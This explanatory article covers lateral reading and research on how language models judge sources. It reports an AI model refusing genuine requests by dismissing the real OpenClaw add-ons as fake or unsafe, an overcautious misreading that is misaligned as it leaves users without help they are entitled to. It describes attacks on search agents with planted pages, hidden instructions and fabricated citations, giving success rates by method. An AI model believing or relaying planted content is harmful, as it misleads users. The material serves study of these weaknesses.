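| Average time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

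Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians could not decide, and 60% of the students chose the breakaway group.

The fact-checkers did better mainly because they looked up what other sources said about the site. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means opening new browser tabs beside the first to learn who is behind a site. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. When he came back, a minute and twenty seconds into the task, he recognised that the advice against singling out groups was about gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

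Most historians and students judged the site by its own pages. Many clicked away from the article, but few tried to find out who was behind it. They liked the logo, the abstract, the .org web address and the lack of advertisements, all of which a forger can copy. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the article's references, and one described them all as academic journals. But four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a conservative legal group.

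The groups were small, and the researchers chose sites whose real nature was well hidden. Leaving the page would have made less difference on an honest site. Even so, most of the historians, who judge documents for a living, did little better than the students. Skill at close reading doesn't seem to help much when a document's author controls everything on the page.

### Teaching people to read laterally

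*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested whether teenagers could learn the fact-checkers' methods. Teachers in an American city gave six one-hour lessons over three months. Pupils who took the lessons scored on average 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who did not, according to *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students* (Martini, Floris and colleagues). This means the average pupil who took the lessons would score higher than about 63% of those who did not. Stanford Graduate School of Education called the trial a randomised experiment, but the paper's abstract describes a matched comparison, in which the two sets of classes may have differed in ways the matching missed.

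*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of lessons in judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect size was 0.42 for all lessons and 0.55 for those that taught lateral reading. Results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from −0.34, meaning the lessons did harm, to 1.44. The effect on how people searched (0.51) was larger than the effect on their judgements of credibility (0.29).

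These averages may be too high, because researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Fendt and colleagues think that unlikely, but one of their own tests suggests otherwise. It estimated that 16% of all results should have been statistically significant, but 51% of the results they collected were.

Shorter lessons in ordinary classrooms have done worse. Martini and colleagues showed Italian pupils a video of about 20 minutes on lateral reading, cognitive biases or tricks used in disinformation. The pupils then rated Instagram posts, half of them scientifically sound, from sources that few had heard of. Among 2,288 pupils, none of the videos significantly improved performance compared with pupils who had not yet seen one.

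Pupils who had no lesson called 77% of the false posts invalid, but called only 32% of the sound posts valid. They distrusted most posts of both kinds, so their distrust was weak evidence that a post was false. Their trust was weak evidence too. If half of all posts are sound, a post that a pupil calls valid has only a 58% chance of being sound. Pupils who watched the video about disinformation's tricks caught more false posts but also rejected more sound ones.

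Pupils who said they had read laterally were more accurate. The video on lateral reading persuaded some pupils to try it, but too few to raise the group's average. Pupils chose whether to search, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

In *Trust, Deference, and Doubt*, Ghiara, Floris and colleagues asked 130 Italian pupils to explain their verdicts on similar posts and sorted the reasons into three groups. Lateral reading was the most common and went with more accurate verdicts, although the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by whether the claim made sense often led to the wrong answer. Pupils relied on surface cues, such as a post's appearance, in only about one case in ten. More than 60% searched outside the post, but Ghiara and colleagues judged only half of the searches effective.

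*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 German adults, also found small gains, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group, partly because the control group had improved too. Learning to check sources probably takes practice. In Fendt and colleagues' data, longer courses in lateral reading had larger effects, though course length was not randomly assigned.

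### When looking up the source misleads

In lateral reading, a reader judges a page by what other people say about whoever is behind it, rather than by their own opinion of the page. This favours established names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has decades of press coverage, while a new organisation has almost none, even if it is honest. The small clinic that nobody has yet rented data from has the same problem.

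Wineburg and McGrew's scoring also favors reputable sources. In the lawsuit task, participants got one point if they found Welch's name only on a questionable site and three if they found it in a well-established newspaper. This rewards good habits, but a student with a low score may still have had the right answer.

A search can also return pages from the people a reader is investigating. One historian left minimumwage.com to look it up, but she typed the name as two words without quotation marks, and all the results came from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" to the search and got more pages from the same organisation, so she gave up and went back to studying the site.

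Better search terms would have helped her, but not someone who looked up bixonimania in May 2024, when only the false posts and preprints mentioned it. Search engines also rank pages partly by how many other sites link to them, and, as with other reputations, the people who add those links may just be copying one another.

Surgisphere is a harder case for lateral reading. A reader who looked up the lead author and journal of its hydroxychloroquine paper would have found that both were famous. The critics found the problems in the paper's own tables. But a reader who looked up Surgisphere itself might have asked how such a small company had signed contracts with 671 hospitals. Looking up the source works best when readers investigate whoever collected the evidence as well as the most famous name attached to it.

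### Asking an AI the same question again

An AI's answer is harder to investigate than a website. Readers can look up who owns a website, but knowing which company runs a chatbot doesn't show them where a particular sentence came from. The sentence may come from the model's training data, from a page the model just retrieved, or from neither. Readers can't see the training data and often can't see the retrieved text.

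She can, however, ask again. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so a model that has no settled answer to a question may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is then

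H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum covers all the groups.

Suppose someone asks ten times when a bridge opened. If all ten answers mean 1931, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0. If four answers mean 1931, three mean 1928, two mean 1940 and one means 1925, the entropy is

0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.85 bits

If ten answers gave ten different years, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. The method groups answers by meaning because ten differently worded answers that all mean 1931 would also score 3.32 bits if it compared only their wording.

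Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models from 2023. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would give 50%, and the result was 79% for semantic entropy and 69% for the version that ignores meaning.

The method catches answers that a model makes up afresh each time, but Farquhar and colleagues make clear that it can't catch an error the model repeats. The altered model in PoisonGPT would presumably name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0, so agreement among one model's answers doesn't show that they are right.

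Web search creates a similar problem. If a chatbot finds the same false page each time, its answers will agree. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model repeats its answer on 90% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Consistent answers then raise the probability that the model is right from 50% to 82%. If its mistakes come from a planted page and it repeats 90% of them too, the probability stays at 50%.

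Asking a question ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking it once. A later paper, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), reduces this with a simple detector trained to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. This helps companies that run models, but a chatbot's customers can't see that activity. They can still ask again by hand, preferably in a new conversation each time, because a model may just repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation.

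Asking a different company's model helps less with repeated errors than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers independently and at random on a question with four options, they would agree only a third of the time. Models learn from many of the same web pages, so a second model's agreement is only partly independent evidence.

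### Opening the citations

Many AI tools now attach links to their answers, so readers can once again judge the sources. A link may be dead, which a reader will see when she opens it, or it may lead to a copy of the article on another site. It may also lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, and she has to read the page to notice this. If the page does support the claim, it may still be wrong, as the bixonimania preprints were, and she has to investigate it to find out.

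In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) tested eight AI search tools for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked the tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the article in the first three results.

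The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Of 200 addresses from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. Other answers credited the wrong publisher or linked to a republished copy instead of the original.

Users could not tell from a confident tone whether a citation was correct, because the tools rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more queries right than the free versions, but they also got more wrong, because they declined fewer queries.

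Identifying an excerpt is an unusual request, so these rates may not apply to ordinary questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) tested questions closer to everyday use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing citations or claims that the cited page did not support, were the most common and appeared in 31%. Major factual errors appeared in 20%, and some answers had both.

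Most of the difference between the assistants came from sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in fewer than 25%. The journalists had asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. This request may have caused some faults that an ordinary question would not.

The assistants were improving. Significant problems appeared in 51% of answers in an earlier BBC test and in 37% of answers in the BBC's share of the later one. The companies have since replaced the models used in both tests and in the Tow Center's, so these percentages don't measure the error rates of chatbots in late 2026. The kinds of failure are a better guide to what a reader should look for.

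A citation can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four early AI search tools sentence by sentence. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. One likely reason is that copying closely from sources makes an answer easy to check but unpleasant to read, so people rate freer writing as more useful even though it strays further from the sources.

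### How often readers open a source

Few people click the links in AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to results pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

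The summary may not have caused all of that difference, since Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions than others. Many of the searches also needed no checking, and a click doesn't prove that someone read the page. But when only one visit in a hundred leads to a cited source, a company whose citations are wrong will seldom hear about it from its users. SOC 2 auditors are also unlikely to hear about mistakes from buyers who never open their reports.

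Readers rarely clicked citations even before chatbots were common. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) found that readers clicked a reference in about one of every 300 page views. They clicked more often on short and poor-quality articles, probably because those articles had not answered their question. A chatbot's answer usually looks complete even when it is wrong, so readers have little reason to click its citations.

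## Experiments on language models: whose word they take

Readers of AI summaries seldom open the sources, so the model often chooses between conflicting pages for them. Researchers study that choice by giving models contradictory texts and varying each text's apparent author, what it cites or how often it appears.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an early test using contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages on both sides. The researchers showed a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, and recorded which side its answer took. They then edited the paragraphs and repeated the test. A paragraph became much more persuasive when they added a line at the top saying it was about the question. Adding scientific references or rewriting it in a neutral tone had no effect or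 made it less persuasive.

The test used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Signs of quality within a text had little effect on them, but they were given no web addresses or publication dates, so the test does not show whether they would have favoured a hospital's website over a blog.

### Invented sources and equally plausible facts

A test with real sources and real facts is hard to interpret, because the model may already know the answer or associate a newspaper with its politics. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, therefore invented both. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities and changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting versions, with neither version more plausible than the other. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social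 media users.

They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with between 3 and 72 billion weights. Each model saw two small tables that disagreed about one fact and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, and defined source preference as

SP = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when the researchers attribute A to a civil registry and B to a social media user. The source preference is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes the effect of anything else that made the model lean towards A. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first or last, and averaged the results over all pairs.

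Government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a fact with a named source over one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers.

This ranking is sensible for a reader with no other information, since a civil registry is usually a better source for a date of birth than a stranger is. But the models had only a name above a table, and nothing showed that the registry had issued the table. A forger could gain the same advantage by typing the registry's name.

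A model's answers about which sources it considers credible do not reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference favored the same source as its choices but more strongly, and in 38 it favored the other source.

### The same post twice

The researchers next set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' version appeared.

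| What the model saw besides the agency's table | Average shift in source preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points | The users' |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | The agency's |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points | The user's |

The number of times a table appeared influenced the models far more than the number of people who provided it. When one user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the agency's.

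A second copy of a post adds no evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agency is ten times as likely to report the true version as the false one, and that each user is twice as likely. If one user contradicts the agency, the odds on the user's version are 2 to 10, a probability of 17%. A second user who checked independently would raise that to 29%, which is still not enough to outweigh the agency. A second copy of the first user's post would leave it at 17%.

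People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. An operation like the Pravda network, which republishes the same stories across many sites, could benefit from both weaknesses.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

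They then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model's preferences. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

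They combined this training with a prompt about credibility. In tests that set a government source against a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples had used only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source that were not in the training data.

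The training has only worked on one small model choosing between tables, where a program could delete the duplicate instead. Copies on the web are often worded differently, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the training would help with those.

### Planted pages in search results

A search agent is a model that can search the web, read the results and search again before answering. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models as search agents. They asked 44 questions that could each lead to a recommendation, on health, finance, law and consumer technology. To saved copies of real Google results, they added invented pages that promoted a particular product or service. They never published these pages on the web.

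The table shows how often the final answer recommended the promoted product, averaged over the 13 models.

| What the researchers planted | Answers that recommended the product |
|---|---|
| Hidden text giving the model orders | 0.3% |
| A search summary that did not match its page | 1.2% |
| Hidden text stating false facts | 2.4% |
| One official-looking source | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seemed independent | 24.8% |
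| Three sources that cited one another | 37.2% |

Differences between models were just as large. Across all these methods, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. These figures apply only when the planted pages are already in the search results. An attacker on the real web would first have to get them there.

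Chen and colleagues also tested repetition, but only on Gemini 3 Flash. Showing the model the same official-looking source two or three times made almost no difference, but adding different sources raised the rate at which it recommended the product from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Whether the planted pages appeared near the top or the bottom of the results did not matter.

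One team had written all the sources, but the model could not tell this from the pages. Trusting them was less reasonable when the sources cited one another, because the citations showed that at least two of the three depended on the first. Yet this method worked best on average.

Counting only outright recommendations also understates the effect. When the sources cited one another and the model still did not recommend the product, its answer moved noticeably towards the promoter's claims in 15% of cases.

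GPT-5.4-mini drafted the planted pages, answered the questions and judged all the answers, so its own low score calls for caution. A model from another company checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with all of them.

### Citations that made true claims look doubtful

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how attaching a citation to a claim affects language models' answers. They paired 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations, making 220,564 prompts, and also presented each claim without a citation. Three models received the full set and four received a sample of 15,000. Another model judged whether each answer contained false information, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's on 1,500 answers.

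Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, made errors on about 18% of true claims without a citation and 37% with a fabricated one. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

Khurana and colleagues attribute this to pressure from authority, but a model that deferred to citations should be more likely to accept a true claim that has one. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini also had error rates 6.5 to 13.9 points lower on false claims when those claims had fabricated citations. A simpler explanation for these three models is that an odd citation made them more likely to reject the claim, true or false.

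The models would have had some reason to be suspicious of the citations, because half came from a different field than the claim, and the "real" citations for general knowledge all came from other fields. Suspicion does not explain every result, though, because two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims.

The study also reports that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation.

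The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. An invented article attributed to Nature had about as much effect as one attributed to an obscure journal. If the models had been taking reputation into account, the Nature article should have had more effect.

Medical language can lend a claim credibility even without a citation. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health by Omar and colleagues, who put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Their material included real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. The models' safeguards could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

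This seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that style hardly matters. But the format of a discharge note suggests a source as well as a tone, because it implies that a doctor wrote the note about a patient. Anyone can imitate that format, just as the bixonimania preprints imitated the format of a research paper.

### Names the model already knows

Invented newspapers have no reputation, so experiments with them can't show how models treat real ones. Khan et al. (2026) report in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that models favour some real sources over others, sometimes so strongly that the content makes no difference. These preferences depend on the model, the task and how the prompt identifies the source, and telling a model to set them aside often didn't remove them.

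These preferences can affect what people read. Khan et al. traced a left-leaning skew in models' news recommendations to the models' greater trust in certain outlets, rather than to what the articles said. They did not establish how the models acquired these preferences.

A model's knowledge of reputations can also be useful. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open-weight models to rate the authority of websites, and compared the ratings with PageRank, a score based on how many important pages link to a site. When Qwen3-32B scored a list of site names, its ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with PageRank. When the prompt also included text from the sites, the correlation fell to 0.63. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.29. The text seems to have made the models rely less on their existing knowledge of the sites.

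Yao and colleagues then used a model's authority ratings to choose which pages it read before answering 120 yes-or-no questions, and its answers became more accurate. They had chosen a mix of well-known and obscure sites for these questions. PageRank measures prominence rather than accuracy, so this filter favours established names, as lateral reading does.

### Advice from someone who is paid

The most favourable results come from tests of whether models account for a speaker's motives. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment in which people judged advice from someone who would earn a bonus. The models received recommendations from four characters, including a stranger and a friend, who stood to gain the same bonuses.

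They compared the models' ratings with a theory of how a rational listener would respond. In this theory, a speaker decides what to recommend by combining two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone who cares only about himself to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. Suppose a bad credit card would cost the listener $50 and earn the speaker a $100 bonus. If λ is 0.5, the joint reward is −25 + 50 = $25, so the speaker has a reason to recommend the card. If λ is 0.9, it is −45 + 10 = −$35, so he does not. A recommendation from the more caring speaker is therefore better evidence that the card is good.

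Wu and colleagues asked each model how much it trusted each character and how attractive it found each bonus, then calculated how a rational listener with those views would rate the product. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with these predictions at 0.91 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.85. The correlations were lower for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and about 0.3 for DeepSeek-R1.

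In a separate guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their estimates more after secretly seeing another player's answer than after receiving that player's advice. This is also rational, because a player has no reason to falsify an answer he thinks nobody will see.

The models did much worse with real advertisements. Wu and colleagues gave three of them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. All the correlations with the rational predictions were below 0.2, and several were close to zero. The models did better on short transcripts than on long ones.

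Part of this drop may be due to the videos. Every speaker in them was promoting a sponsor, so their incentives probably varied less than bonuses from $0 to $1,000, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. But the models could apparently judge motives better than they did by default, because adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives improved most of the results. In one version of the test, it raised GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31.

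### A guess that returns as a record

AI agents often save notes to read later. If an agent writes down a guess, a later session may retrieve it in the same format as a fact from a database. The guess would then gain credibility without anyone having checked it.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested part of this problem on Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code of a made-up item or decline to answer. When nothing in the conversation gave a code for the item, it always declined. When one of its own earlier messages stated a false code, the model never repeated it (0 of 22 trials). When a record from a lookup tool stated the false code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials. In a second study four days later, the model repeated the false code in 0 of 24 trials when it came from an earlier message and 7 of 24 when it came from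 the tool.

In a third study, the user told the model in advance to inspect two records, one from the tool and one in plain text. The model repeated the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool's record, and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. This changed the interpretation, because a tool result had no advantage over text that the user had introduced as a record.

Following the record was also reasonable, since the model had no sign that the code was wrong. The result is weak evidence of how the model would treat a record that conflicted with something it knew.

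In one version of the first study, Bronder added fields to the tool's record, including one that marked it as "unchecked". The false code still appeared in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was right, the model gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the added fields. There were too few trials, and too many changes at once, to show that warning labels do harm, but the results don't suggest that they help.

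Letting the model check the record worked much better. In another run, Bronder gave it a tool that always returned the true code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false answer. The check was free and perfectly reliable, which checks outside an experiment rarely are.

### Why the results differ

| Study | When the models came out | Could the model search or check? | Form of answer | What influenced the answer |
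|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 2023 | No | Yes or no | Relevance to the question |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 to early 2025 | No | Mostly ratings | Speakers' motives, in simple cases |
| Schuster and colleagues | 2024 to early 2025 | No | One of two options | Kind of source, and repetition even more |
| Khurana and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | No | Free text | Presence of a citation |
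| Chen and colleagues | 2025 to 2026 | Yes | Free text | Number of sources that seemed separate |
| Bronder | 2026 | In one run | One of four words | Whether the task presented the text as a record |

Age explains some of these differences. The researchers showed the oldest models only paragraphs, which gave them little chance to judge a source. But newer models are not reliably harder to fool. The search agents were all released within about a year of one another, and the rate at which they recommended the promoted product ranged from 0% to 31.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company as the agent that was never fooled, recommended it in 12.5% of cases.

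The studies disagree most about repetition, which changed the preferences of all 13 models in one study and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash in another. The way each study measured answers may be part of the reason. Schuster and colleagues measured changes in the probability of A or B, so even a small shift counted, while Chen and colleagues counted only answers that recommended the product. In Chen's test, the repeated page also competed with several real search results rather than a single table. Nobody appears to have run both tests on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models.

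When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order, so being forced to choose does not explain the preference for institutions. Most of them rarely used the option, even though the two tables were equally plausible and the models had no way to know the answer. The researchers did not rerun the repetition test with this option.

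Searching helps only if it reaches a reliable source. Bronder's checking tool was always right, but in the experiment with planted pages, related searches could return more planted pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and still recommended the product in 9.1% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times and was rarely fooled, probably because it relied more on what it had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that some results might be coordinated and based its answer on the others.

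### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat outside text. OpenAI's Model Spec says that instructions in web pages, files and tool results have no authority by default, and that a model should treat them as information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar rule, and adds that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

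A model that doesn't obey instructions on web pages may still believe false claims on them. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 2.3% of cases when hidden text ordered it to, but in 18.2% when the hidden text stated false facts instead. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has focused on instructions and largely neglected false evidence.

Chen and colleagues also tested a prompt that instructed the model to examine its sources, compare them and watch for hidden instructions. It reduced the share of cases in which the model recommended the product from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to about 6% for MiniMax-M2.7. The prompt gave the model no information about who had written the pages, so a model comparing three planted sources would still have found that they agreed. They think search systems need to track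 where pages come from and check whether they are independent.

A more suspicious model can also reject things that are genuine. In ten further scenarios, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers, and in eight scenarios it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time, and GPT-5.4-mini told the user to install it every time.
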